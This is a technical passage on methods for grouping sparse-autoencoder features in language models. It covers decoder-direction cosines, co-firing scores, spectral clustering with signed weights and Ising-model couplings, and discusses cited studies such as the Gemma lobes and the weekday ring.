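Real features also overlap more than random ones. If every feature had a component of 0.3 along one common direction, each pair's cosine would rise by 0.09, almost six times the typical random value. An equal rise for every pair leaves the eigenvectors of L unchanged, but it can lift unrelated pairs above a threshold. The rise may also be uneven. If a thousand otherwise unrelated features had a component of 0.75 along a common direction, their cosines with one another would be about 0.56, so a threshold of 0.5 would join them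 all. Subtracting the average direction before computing cosines would help show how much of a group depends on this kind of overlap.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that the variance of SAE features falls off as a power law across successive principal axes. This uneven spread raises the typical cosine between features. If pᵢ is the share of the features' squared length along axis i, the mean squared cosine of two randomly chosen features is Σpᵢ². With equal shares in 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.016. If the shares fell in proportion to 1/i, a rate chosen here for illustration, it would be about 0.14.

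Groups that look separate on a heatmap can still have links between them. In *Basic Structure*, Li, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared toy embeddings of five family relations and described their cosine table as block-diagonal. The average cosine was about 0.72 within blocks and 0.18 between them. Using these averages as edge weights gives a connected graph, whose Laplacian has only one zero eigenvalue. The second eigenvector still separates the blocks perfectly, so spectral clustering would recover the groups exactly even though they are not separate components.

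### Density-based and subspace clustering

HDBSCAN, a common density-based clustering method, can in effect give each group its own threshold. It first measures how crowded each point's neighbourhood is, and treats points in sparse neighbourhoods as farther from everything else. It then tracks the connected components as the allowed distance shrinks, keeps the groups that persist longest, and labels the remaining points as noise.

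When HDBSCAN clusters features by decoder direction, it labels most of them as noise and leaves them ungrouped. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, it left more than 90% of features ungrouped in every layer. In GPT-2 small, it grouped at most about 35% of features, and reached that level in only one layer. Some of the groups are easy to recognise, including one for compass directions and one for weekdays that also contains "yesterday". Leaving a feature ungrouped is often more sensible than forcing it into one of 1,000 groups, but the groups then cover only a minority of the dictionary.

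*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups features by shared subspace instead of pairwise cosine. Its method, k-subspace clustering, works like k-means but replaces each centre with a low-dimensional subspace and assigns each feature to the subspace that fits it best. Two features on opposite sides of a circle have a cosine of −1 but lie in the same plane, so the method can group them without needing a chain of neighbouring features to link them. The number of groups still has to be chosen in advance, and the paper uses 512 and 768. It keeps candidate groups with an estimated dimension of at least three, which excludes flat circles.

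### Different training seeds

An SAE's initial weights are random, so two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can learn different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. The similarities fell into two clear clusters, one of close matches and one of "orphan" features whose partners were fairly unrelated. For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features had a close match.

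Some of this instability is expected if concepts occupy several dimensions. Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on a single circle and noted that it had no natural choice of feature directions. Three features spaced 120° apart, with non-negative firing strengths, are enough to reach every point in a plane. An SAE trained with a different seed might learn the same three directions rotated by 60°. Each feature's best match would then have a cosine of only 0.5, although both sets span the same plane.

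*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) studies this over many seeds. It takes one SAE as an anchor, trains others on the same data with the same settings, and estimates how often each anchor feature reappears with a cosine of at least 0.7. As the title indicates, the spaces that features span are more reproducible than the features. Under the cosine test, the rotated triples would count as three failures even though their plane had not changed.

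This favours groups over single features, but only if the grouping step finds the same spaces each time. Checking that requires clustering the features of each seed's SAE separately and comparing the spaces the groups span. Rerunning k-means on the same SAE tests only the final step of the calculation.

Matched features with a high cosine similarity may still affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether removing each feature has the same effect on the output, and reporting how many pairs pass. On DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Researchers who want to use a group of features to change a model's behaviour could apply the same test to the whole group.

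### Comparison with token graphs

Decoder directions don't record which texts features fire on. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) compares them with two affinities based on such texts, using 2,048 features from layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The first affinity measures how similar two features' graphs are. Each feature's graph is small and contains the tokens that appear near its strong activations, with edges between tokens that appear together. The second affinity compares only how often each token appears near the activations.

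They divided the features into ten groups with k-means, not spectral clustering, and labelled each feature by its most common kind of token, such as letters or symbols. Purity is the share of features that carry the most common label in their group:

| Affinity | Overall purity | Purity of groups dominated by letters |
|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | No such group |
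| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

Grouping by decoder cosine gave an overall purity of 0.754. Symbol features were the most common kind in every group, so this is just their share of the sample. Putting all 2,048 features in one group would have given the same score. Token graphs scored barely higher, and only one of their ten groups had a majority of letter features.

The groups from the decoder cosine and token graphs had an adjusted Rand index of 0.002, which is about the level expected by chance. Identical groups would score 1. Token counts matched the labels best, but they had an advantage because the labels also came from each feature's most common tokens.

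This is weak evidence against grouping by direction. Ten groups of about 200 features are far coarser than a group of weekday features, and the text came from artificial templates designed to vary in surface form. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present token graphs as a complement to other methods. Still, the comparison shows that features with similar directions can fire on different kinds of tokens.

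### Is the weekday group a ring?

Engels and colleagues also tested whether Mistral 7B uses the weekday group. The model correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In the plane found by clustering, they then moved the starting day's activation to another day's position on the circle, and they replaced the rest of the activation with its average. On average, the score for the original answer fell to 2.01 below the score for the answer that fitted the new day. A circle fitted directly to the task's activations gave a difference of 2.58.

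The plane from clustering also worked better in other layers. Both circles came from layer 8, but when Engels and colleagues used them in layer 6, the difference was 2.32 for the clustered plane, while the directly fitted circle had almost no effect. This result is much stronger evidence than a recognisable plot because it shows that the model uses information in the group's plane.

They then asked whether positions between two days have a meaning. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous circle of time. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined this claim, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations of the seven days and moved activations along it in equal steps.

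Steering in layer 2 changed the model's output little near each day and rapidly between days, so the results looked like seven separate states. Steering in layer 28, close to the output, gave a much smoother change, which may explain why earlier work had found a continuous response.

Time of day shifted activations along the ring by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the weekday plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but mostly outside the weekday plane.

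Gupta and colleagues also tried sentences that were ambiguous between two days. These moved activations towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. On web text, activations had a scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius around each day's average, which hid the gaps between days. Much of this scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. Subtracting that shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius and revealed seven clusters.

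The evidence against a continuous ring is good for time of day and uncertainty, but it doesn't cover every possible meaning. Engels and colleagues found a "weekend" representation between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral, and "winter" between December and January. Gupta and colleagues did not test these, and they point out that weekdays are naturally discrete, so a concept like colour might behave differently.

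If the days really are seven spokes, the group may not meet the definition of irreducibility that motivated the search. Each spoke lies on a line, and activations for different days never occur together, so under a strict reading the representation is a mixture of simpler parts and therefore reducible. It can still score well on the approximate tests because no single line contains most of the points. The features for the seven days belong together in either case because they share a plane that Mistral uses for calendar arithmetic.

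## Grouping sparse-autoencoder features by which fire together

Co-firing scores capture when features fire, which decoder directions do not. To compute them, a researcher runs text through the model, records which features are active on each token, passage or document, and scores every pair of features by how often both are active. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, August 2024) is an early example.

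### Feature families

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a whole text for use in search. They embedded the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. Each field had its own SAEs, with between 3,072 and 9,216 features. An abstract has only one vector, so two features fire together if both are active for the same abstract.

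They were looking for feature families, each consisting of a broad "parent" feature and several narrower "children":

1. Keep only features whose written explanations predict well when they fire.
2. For each pair, divide the number of abstracts on which both fire by the number on which the first fires, and delete scores below 0.1.
3. Keep only the maximum spanning tree, the loop-free set of edges with the largest total weight.
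4. Point each edge from the feature that fires more often to the one that fires less often. A family is a feature with no incoming edge, together with everything reachable from it.
5. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in all, then drop families that nearly duplicate others.

This method uses no eigenvectors, and its families can overlap, unlike k-means groups. The threshold of 0.1 is far above chance for most features. In the smallest SAE, 16 of the 3,072 features fire on each abstract, so the average feature fires on about 0.5% of abstracts and would score about 0.005 with an unrelated feature. But a feature that fires on more than 10% of abstracts would pass the threshold with most others by chance, and step 4 would then make it a parent.

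O'Neill and colleagues conjectured that sorting the features by family would turn the co-firing table into blocks along the diagonal. They tested this by comparing the average co-firing inside the blocks with the average outside:

| Features in the SAE | Ratio, astrophysics | Ratio, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 5.13 | 8.35 |
| 6,144 | 4.72 | 7.33 |
| 9,216 | 2.00 | 1.78 |

Exact components would have only zeros outside the blocks, and these tables are far from that. In a table of 1,000 features, each member of a family of six has five edges within the family and 994 outside it. If the family's ratio is 5.13 and the average outside edge has weight 1, the member's inside edges total about 26 and its outside edges total 994, so about 97% of its edge weight leads out of the family. When O'Neill and colleagues also accounted for how strongly the features fired, the ratio was close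 to 1 for two of the three machine-learning SAEs, which means almost no block structure.

The blocks are also partly empty, because child features fire with their parent feature but rarely with one another. In the astrophysics SAEs, parent–child pairs fired together roughly 7 to 12 times as often as pairs of children.

Many families still had a recognisable subject. A language model wrote one description for each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.73 and 0.86. However, only 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family that met the paper's standard for a clean description. In a search engine, adjusting a whole family changed the results about as accurately as adjusting one feature. It beat rewording the query only when the adjustment weakened the family.

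### Phi, Jaccard and overlap

Suppose two features fire at rates p and q, and together at rate r, where a rate is a share of tokens, passages or documents. The three main scores are:

- Jaccard similarity: r / (p + q − r), the share of cases with either feature that have both.
- Overlap coefficient: r / min(p, q), the share of the rarer feature's cases that also have the other.
- Phi coefficient: (r − pq) / √(p(1−p)q(1−q)), the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. It is zero if the features fire independently.

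Simple matching, a fourth score, is the share of cases in which the two features agree, whether both fire or both stay silent.

Consider a nested pair, such as a feature for one programming function and a feature for code in general. The first fires at a rate of 0.001, the second at 0.1, and the first only ever fires with the second. The scores for this pair and three others are:

| Pair | Phi | Jaccard | Overlap | Simple matching |
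|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, rates 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated, both rates 0.1 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Unrelated, both rates 0.001 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| Never together, both rates 0.1 | −0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Only overlap gives the nested pair a perfect score. Phi gives it only 0.095, although that is the highest phi possible for two features with these firing rates. Jaccard scores it lower than two unrelated features that both fire often. Simple matching gives its highest score to two unrelated rare features, because both are almost always inactive.

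Overlap has the opposite weakness. A feature that is always active has an overlap of 1 with every other feature, so overlap can link the whole dictionary to a few common features. Of the four scores, only phi subtracts the co-firing expected by chance.

### Lobes in Gemma 2 2B

*The Geometry of Concepts*, by Li, Michaud and colleagues, applied spectral clustering to co-firing among about 16,000 SAE features on layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, took up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each, and counted two features as firing together if both reached a strength above 1 anywhere in the same block. With blocks this long, features that belong to the same kind of document can count as firing together even if they never fire on the same token.

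They called the resulting groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. When they used phi as the affinity and formed two groups, one lobe was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose lobe mainly split into one part for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. Jaccard, overlap, simple matching and the Dice score (a close relative of Jaccard) also produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

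The main question was whether features that fire together also have similar directions. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how well these groups matched the lobes. Their measure was adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The match was 954 standard deviations better than when they shuffled the labels of the cosine groups.
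- They trained a simple linear classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and tested it on features it had not seen. It did 74 standard deviations better than classifiers trained on random directions.

Phi gave the best match with direction on both tests. The results show that firing and direction are related. This was already likely, since a feature fires when the activation vector lines up with its encoder direction, and features with similar decoder directions often have similar encoder directions.

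A modest match between two groupings can also be many standard deviations above chance, because with 16,000 features, shuffled labels almost never match by more than a tiny amount. If both groupings split the features into equal halves, 954 standard deviations corresponds to an adjusted mutual information of only about 0.06, with about 64% of features on matching sides. If both split them into ten equal groups, it corresponds to about 0.16.

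Neither test shows whether the graph has an eigengap. Li and colleagues chose two and three groups themselves and did not report the eigenvalues. If features were spread evenly along a scale from pure code to pure prose, with both their firing and their directions changing gradually, spectral clustering would still divide them, as it does the ring of 100 nodes, and both tests would still give extremely significant results. The lobes are therefore good evidence of large-scale organisation, but only weak evidence of two or three distinct groups.

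### Why co-firing graphs are connected

Unrelated features often fire in the same long block by chance. The SAE in the lobe study averaged 41 active features per token, so the average feature fired on about 0.25% of tokens. If it fired independently on each token, it would fire in about 47% of blocks of 256 tokens. Two such features would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.31, compared with about 0.001 if we counted only firing on the same token. Real features fire in bursts, and the lobe study ignored weak firing, so the true figures are lower. But even two features that each fire on only one token in 100,000 would share a block about once in 200,000 blocks, so most pairs would have an edge.

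Phi removes this effect on average, but not for every pair. Over 200,000 independent blocks, the phi of two unrelated features has a standard deviation of about 0.002, and it is positive for roughly half of such pairs. If we set negative values to zero, each feature still has edges to thousands of unrelated features.

Shared topics create much stronger edges. Suppose a fifth of the blocks contain code, and two features each fire in half of those blocks and nowhere else. Within code, they fire independently. Across all blocks, each fires in 10% and both fire in 5%, so their phi is 0.44. The edge shows that both features belong to code, which may be enough for finding lobes. But it is misleading for finding features that work together, and removing such indirect links requires a measure of conditional dependence.

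A single unusual token can have a similar effect. In a post on the LessWrong forum, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom built co-firing graphs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using Jaccard similarity and counting two features as firing together only when both were active on the same token. In Gemma, many features fired together on the special token that marks the start of a text, so Clarke and colleagues ignored special tokens when counting co-firing in that model.

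The researchers' graphs still had very many weak edges. They searched for a threshold at which the largest connected component had at most 200 features, and used the components as groups. The components are exact only because the researchers raised the threshold until the graph broke up. Most components were single features.

Some of the larger groups showed patterns that can't be seen by examining one feature at a time. One group in Gemma fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantities. A central feature is active in every case, and others respond to "one of", "some of" or "all of". For "many of", the "some of" feature fires more strongly than the "all of" feature, while for "almost all of", the "all of" feature is stronger. Clarke and colleagues also found that groups became smaller and rarer in larger SAEs, so co-firing groups may partly result from SAEs having too few features.

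### Dense features

A few features fire on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) study features that fire on more than 10% of tokens and call them dense latents ("latent" is another word for a feature). Their figures imply that an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B has just over 100 dense latents. The share of features that are dense is stable across the middle layers and rises in the last two.

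A single frequently firing feature is enough to connect a co-firing graph. If a feature fires independently on 10% of tokens, the chance that it never fires in a block of 256 tokens is about 2 in a trillion. It therefore shares a block with every other feature that fires, and any score that doesn't correct for chance gives it an edge to all of them.

Sun and colleagues found good evidence that dense features come from the model's activations rather than from errors in training, which is a reason not to delete them. They removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. Some dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, some separate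 content words from other words, and some help control how confident the model is in its next prediction. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features.

Some features stay active over long stretches of text and seem to track the current subject, so their meaning changes from one document to the next. Sun and colleagues steered the model with 11 pairs of these features and asked a language model which feature's example texts each output resembled. The answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. Such features are particularly awkward to group by co-firing, because a score averaged over a whole corpus would link each one to many subjects, although the feature may represent only one at a time.

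Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Most of those that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder directions are both almost exactly opposite to their own. The SAE needs two features to represent both directions along a line because firing strengths can't be negative.

Whether such a pair is grouped together depends on the affinity. Suppose each feature fires on 40% of tokens, but never on the same token as the other. Their phi coefficient across tokens is −0.67. If we instead count blocks of 256 tokens, and their firing is spread throughout the text, both fire in nearly every block and their Jaccard similarity is close to 1. The cosine between their directions is close to −1, so a graph of directions has no edge between them if we set negative weights to zero, and a very strong one if we take absolute values.

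### Negative scores

Phi is negative when two features fire together less often than they would by chance, and cosines can be negative too. The theorem on connected components requires nonnegative edge weights, so it doesn't apply to a graph built from either score without some correction.

Phi can be strongly negative for common features but not for rare ones. Two features that never fire in the same block have a phi of −1 if each fires in half of the blocks, but only −0.001 if each fires in 0.1% of them.

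Li and colleagues used the spectral clustering function in the Python library scikit-learn with its default settings. Their paper describes no correction for negative scores, and the library doesn't make one for a similarity table that the user supplies. According to the documentation, users should supply only non-negative similarities, but the function does not check for negative values. In the library's test file, *test_spectral.py*, the developers skip one similarity measure because its negative values don't make sense for spectral clustering.

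The phrase "default settings" leaves it unclear how the lobe study ran the clustering function. By default, the function treats each row of a table as a data point and computes Gaussian similarities, which are never negative, between the rows. Clustering a precomputed table of phi scores or cosines requires a different option. The paper's description fits this option better. If the study used it, the negative scores entered the Laplacian unchanged.

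The function's normalised Laplacian, L_sym, is also undefined if a feature's negative scores outweigh its positive ones, because the feature's degree is then negative and has no real square root. In a graph of raw cosines, this happens to any feature whose direction points away from the sum of the others.

The scikit-learn library also treats the exact case, in which the graph is disconnected, as a mistake. According to the notes on its *spectral_clustering* function, the graph should have only one connected component. One of the library's tests runs the function on two tight clusters of points whose nearest-neighbour graph is disconnected. The test checks that the function gives a warning and still groups every point correctly, as we would expect from the theorem.

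### Clipping, absolute values and the signed Laplacian

A small example shows how the possible corrections differ. Suppose half of all blocks are code and half are prose. Two features fire in every code block and only there, and two others fire in every prose block and only there. Phi is 1 within each pair and −1 between features from different pairs.

| Treatment of negative weights | Eigenvalues | Result |
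|---|---|---|
| Set them to zero (clipping) | 0, 0, 2, 2 | Two exact components |
| Take absolute values | 0, 4, 4, 4 | No groups, since all edges are equal |
| Use the signed Laplacian | 0, 4, 4, 4 | The zero eigenvector is 1 on code and −1 on prose |
| Keep them in the ordinary L | −4, 0, 0, 0 | The eigenvector for −4 separates code from prose |

Taking absolute values discards the signs, as it did in the weight graphs. This makes more sense for directions if the aim is to put opposite directions in the same group.

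The signed Laplacian keeps the negative weights in W but defines each node's degree as the total of the absolute weights. The formula for f′Lf then becomes

½ Σᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ| (fᵢ − sᵢⱼfⱼ)²,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 for a positive edge and −1 for a negative one. By the same argument as for the original theorem, no eigenvalue is negative, and in a null vector nodes joined by a positive edge have equal entries while nodes joined by a negative edge have opposite entries.

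Following the edges from one node fixes the entries of the whole component, but the edges may conflict. They are consistent only if the component is balanced, meaning its nodes form two groups with all positive edges inside the groups and all negative edges between them. *Spectral Theory of Unsigned and Signed Graphs. Applications to Graph Clustering* (2016) gives an equivalent condition, that every closed loop has an even number of negative edges. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of balanced connected components, as *Applications of Structural Balance in Signed Social Networks* (2014) explains. A component with only positive edges is balanced, with one group empty, so the original theorem is a special case.

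This count is a poor guide to the number of groups. In the example, there is one zero but two groups. With three equally common topics and two features for each, the phi between topics is −0.5. Any three features from different topics then form a loop with three negative edges, so the graph is unbalanced. The eigenvalues of the signed Laplacian are 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 and 4. None is zero, although the topics are perfectly distinct, and choosing the number of groups by the eigengap would give two. Clipping gives three exact components and three zeros.

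A language model's features cover far more than two topics, so a signed graph of them would almost certainly be unbalanced. *Applications of Structural Balance in Signed Social Networks* reports that networks of people who mark one another as friends or foes are also unbalanced. The smallest eigenvalue was above zero in every large network it examined.

Specialists in signed graphs disagree about which matrix is best. *On spectral partitioning of signed graphs* (2017) argues for the ordinary Laplacian, with its negative eigenvalues, and says that the signed Laplacian can encourage cuts through positive edges. The ordinary Laplacian works well in the two-topic example, as long as we don't normalise it. *Clustering Signed Networks with the Geometric Mean of Laplacians* (2017) traces serious flaws in the existing signed Laplacians to how they average positive and negative edges, and proposes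 a geometric mean instead.

For SAE features, clipping seems the best starting point. It restores the theorem's condition, and for rare features it discards only very small values of phi. Clipping can't disconnect the graph if chance and shared topics have already linked all the features through positive edges.

### Mutual information and the Leiden method

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used co-firing groups for a practical purpose: predicting what a model will learn from a set of preferred and rejected answers. They trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B and grouped the features as follows:

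1. For each pair, compute the mutual information between their on/off firing, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.
2. Divide it by √(HₐHᵦ), where Hₐ and Hᵦ are the entropies of the two features, which measure how uncertain each one's firing is.
3. Keep the 1% of pairs with the highest scores as weighted edges.
4. Divide the graph into communities with the Leiden method.
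5. Drop communities with fewer than four features.

This left 814 groups. The Leiden method starts with each node in its own group and moves nodes between groups to improve a quality score such as modularity. It then merges each group into a single node and repeats, with an extra step that keeps every group internally connected. The user doesn't have to choose the number of groups, but that number still depends on other settings, including how many edges to keep.

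Mutual information is never negative, so it satisfies the sign condition without clipping, and like phi it is zero for independent features. But it is also positive for features that fire together less often than chance. Two features with rates of 0.1 that never fire together have a normalised score of 0.034, compared with 0.046 for the nested pair with rates 0.001 and 0.1. If two features each fire in half of the samples and never in the same one, their score is 1, the same as for two identical features. An edge in this graph may therefore join features that replace each other as well as features that fire together.

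With 65,000 features, keeping 1% of the pairs leaves about 21 million edges, an average of about 650 per feature. A random graph of this size is usually connected once its nodes average about 11 edges. Edges in a real feature graph are much less evenly spread, so some features may have none, but most of the others probably belong to one large component. If so, the 814 groups are approximate groups within that component.

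The groups still helped predict how training would change a model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues measured whether each group's features fired more often in the preferred or the rejected answers, across about 260,000 pairs of answers. They then trained the model on these preferences and measured how its answers changed. Predictions based on the first measurement accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes between groups. That measurement also showed that the data favored answers that complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model scored worse on a safety test.

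This is stronger evidence than a list of groups with plausible names, because the predictions could have failed. It supports using the groups to summarise data, but it doesn't support their exact boundaries, because moving a few features between groups would hardly change a group's average, and a different grouping might have predicted the changes just as well.

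## Separating direct from indirect dependence between features

Two features that fire only in code have a high phi even if code is all they have in common. To remove such links, we can check whether knowing the state of one feature still helps predict the other once we know the state of every other feature in the dictionary. If it doesn't, the two are conditionally independent.

### A common cause

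Suppose an SAE has a feature C for code, a feature A for loops and a feature B for error messages. C fires in half of all texts. A and B each fire in 80% of the texts where C fires and in 20% of the rest. Once we know whether C fires, A and B are independent.

A and B both fire in 34% of texts, compared with 25% expected by chance, so their correlation is 0.36. This correlation comes entirely from C. Among the texts where C fires, A and B each fire in 80%, and both fire in 64%, exactly as expected if they were independent within those texts.

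The covariance matrix records how each pair of features varies together, and its inverse separates direct from indirect dependence. For data that follow a bell curve in many dimensions, an entry of the inverse is zero exactly when the two variables are conditionally independent. On/off firing doesn't follow a bell curve, so Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each firing pattern a probability proportional to

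exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features directly favour firing together and negative if they avoid each other. It is zero exactly when they are conditionally independent, provided that every firing pattern is possible.

| Pair | Correlation | Entry of the inverse | Ising coupling |
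|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.6 | −0.94 | 0.69 |
| B and C | 0.6 | −0.94 | 0.69 |
| A and B | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

(Entries of the inverse have the opposite sign to the dependence they describe.)

### Why the zeros don't create new components

The edge between A and B has gone, but both still have an edge to C, so the graph remains connected. In general, conditioning can remove edges inside a component of the raw covariance graph but can't split the component. If no path of non-zero couplings joins two groups, the groups are independent, so every ordinary covariance between them is zero and the raw covariance graph was already disconnected.

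The conditional graph can still make approximate groups easier to find. Suppose two groups have ten features each, and only one central feature in each group depends directly on the other group. The raw graph may connect all 100 pairs of features from different groups, while the conditional graph connects only one. But edges inside the groups may also disappear, which makes the groups themselves easier to cut.

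The coupling between A and B is zero only when C is in the dictionary. If the SAE has no feature for code, the coupling is 0.38. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) lists unobserved common causes like this as one limitation of estimating an inverse covariance. Other features can partly make up for the missing one. If 20 features all have a correlation of 0.36 with one another, holding the other 18 fixed reduces the correlation between any two to about 0.05.

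Conditioning can also add edges. Suppose features for months and for numbers fire independently, and a feature for dates fires mainly when both do. If the month feature fires and the date feature doesn't, the number feature is probably inactive. So the month and number features depend on each other once we condition on the date feature, even though they are independent without conditioning.

### Sampling error and the penalty

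When the correlation between A and B with C held fixed is estimated from 10,000 texts, it has a standard error of about 0.01, so the estimate will almost never be exactly zero. *Joint Precision Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the estimated inverse is often noisy and needs many samples, especially when there are many variables. An SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs to estimate.

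The usual remedy is the graphical lasso, which estimates the inverse covariance matrix while penalising the sum of its absolute entries. A larger penalty λ sets more entries to exactly zero, which can split the graph into separate components. Mazumder and Hastie (2011), in *Exact Covariance Thresholding into Connected Components for large-scale Graphical Lasso*, proved that these are the same components we would get by deleting every covariance with absolute value λ or less from the original covariance matrix. If we scale the variables so that their covariances are correlations, the graphical lasso therefore finds the same components as thresholding absolute phi at λ, although the edges inside a component can differ.

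Kuang, Geng and Page (2017), in *A Screening Rule for ℓ1-Regularized Ising Model Estimation*, proved the corresponding result for the Ising model. So a penalised model can have exact components, but a graph search on thresholded covariances would find them without fitting the model.

The penalty also affects rare features more than common ones. With states of 1 and −1, a feature that fires at rate p has a covariance of at most 4p(1 − p) with any other feature. If 64 of 32,768 features fire on each token, the average feature fires on about 0.2% of tokens, so its covariances are at most 0.008. In an exact fit, a penalty above 0.008 isolates that feature from all others, even one that always fires with it. For a feature that fires on 10% of tokens, the limit is 0.36.

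Fitting a large Ising model exactly is impractical because the problem is NP-hard. *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (2010) develops a common substitute, which predicts each variable from all the others in a separate penalised regression. Bhalla and colleagues use the closely related pseudo-likelihood method, which fits all the predictions together and requires Jᵢⱼ to equal Jⱼᵢ. Kuang and colleagues warn that their theorem no longer holds strictly for either method, although in their experiments it identified the right groups for separate regressions.

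*Interaction Screening* (2016) proves that, under suitable conditions, its method recovers every edge correctly from samples. The method estimates the couplings, then sets those below half the weakest true coupling to zero. Nobody knows the weakest true coupling between a language model's features, so this threshold is another setting to choose.

### What TopK does to the couplings

A TopK SAE keeps exactly k features active on every input, which makes most firing patterns impossible. This breaks the link between zero couplings and conditional independence. Suppose we know the state of every feature except two. If k − 1 of the others are active, exactly one of the two must be active, so the state of one determines the state of the other, even if their meanings are unrelated.

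The couplings are also no longer unique. When the number of active features is fixed, the sum of sᵢsⱼ over all pairs is the same for every allowed pattern, so adding the same constant to every coupling leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A coupling of zero therefore has no special meaning until the penalty selects one solution.

In a large dictionary, the effect on any one pair may be small. If a TopK SAE activated features at random from a dictionary of 512, any two would have a correlation of only about −0.002. The effect is also milder for BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active features over a batch of inputs rather than the number for each input. Bhalla and colleagues used ordinary TopK SAEs on artificial data and a BatchTopK SAE to search for groups in Llama 3.1 8B.

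### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues were looking for groups of features that together represent one continuous concept, such as temperature. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent the curve or surface that such a concept forms:

| Regime | Number of features | How they fire | Couplings in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the number of dimensions the structure needs | All together on every input | Mostly positive |
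| Shattering | Many more | Each in its own region, rarely together | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | In overlapping subsets | Mixed |

One way to separate the regimes is to count each positive coupling in a group as 1 and each negative one as −1, then take the average. A small group with an average near 1 indicates capture, a large group with an average near −1 indicates shattering, and a large group with an average near 0 indicates dilution. For example, suppose 12 features are arranged around a circle, and each has positive couplings to the two nearest features on each side and negative couplings to the rest. There are 24 positive and 42 negative pairs, so the average is −0.27. Whether this counts as dilution depends on the cut-off the researcher chooses.

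Negative couplings matter because features that never fire together can still belong to the same concept. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of its work, one feature covers the cold end of a temperature curve and another covers extreme heat. Setting negative scores to zero, which makes sense for phi, would remove any direct link between them. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use the absolute values of the couplings as edge weights.

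Showing that two rare features fire together less often than they would by chance takes a lot of data. Two unrelated features that each fire on 0.2% of tokens fire together about four times in a million tokens. Finding no joint firings in a million tokens would be only moderate evidence of a negative coupling, and among hundreds of millions of pairs, many would have none by chance.

### The synthetic test

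Bhalla and colleagues first tested the couplings on artificial activations with known structures. They made 48 shapes, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments, and oriented them randomly in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus very slight noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million of these data points, allowing between 3 and 25 active features, and fitted an Ising model to the firing patterns.

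The coupling table had one clean block per shape when about 8 to 16 features were active. When fewer were active, the shapes shared features and the blocks were weak. When more were active, each shape had redundant features and its block broke up.

This range is plausible because the shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average, counting a line segment as one, so representing four of them takes about 10.5 features. But the paper's direct measure of capture peaked near four active features, so the blocks were not cleanest where capture was best.

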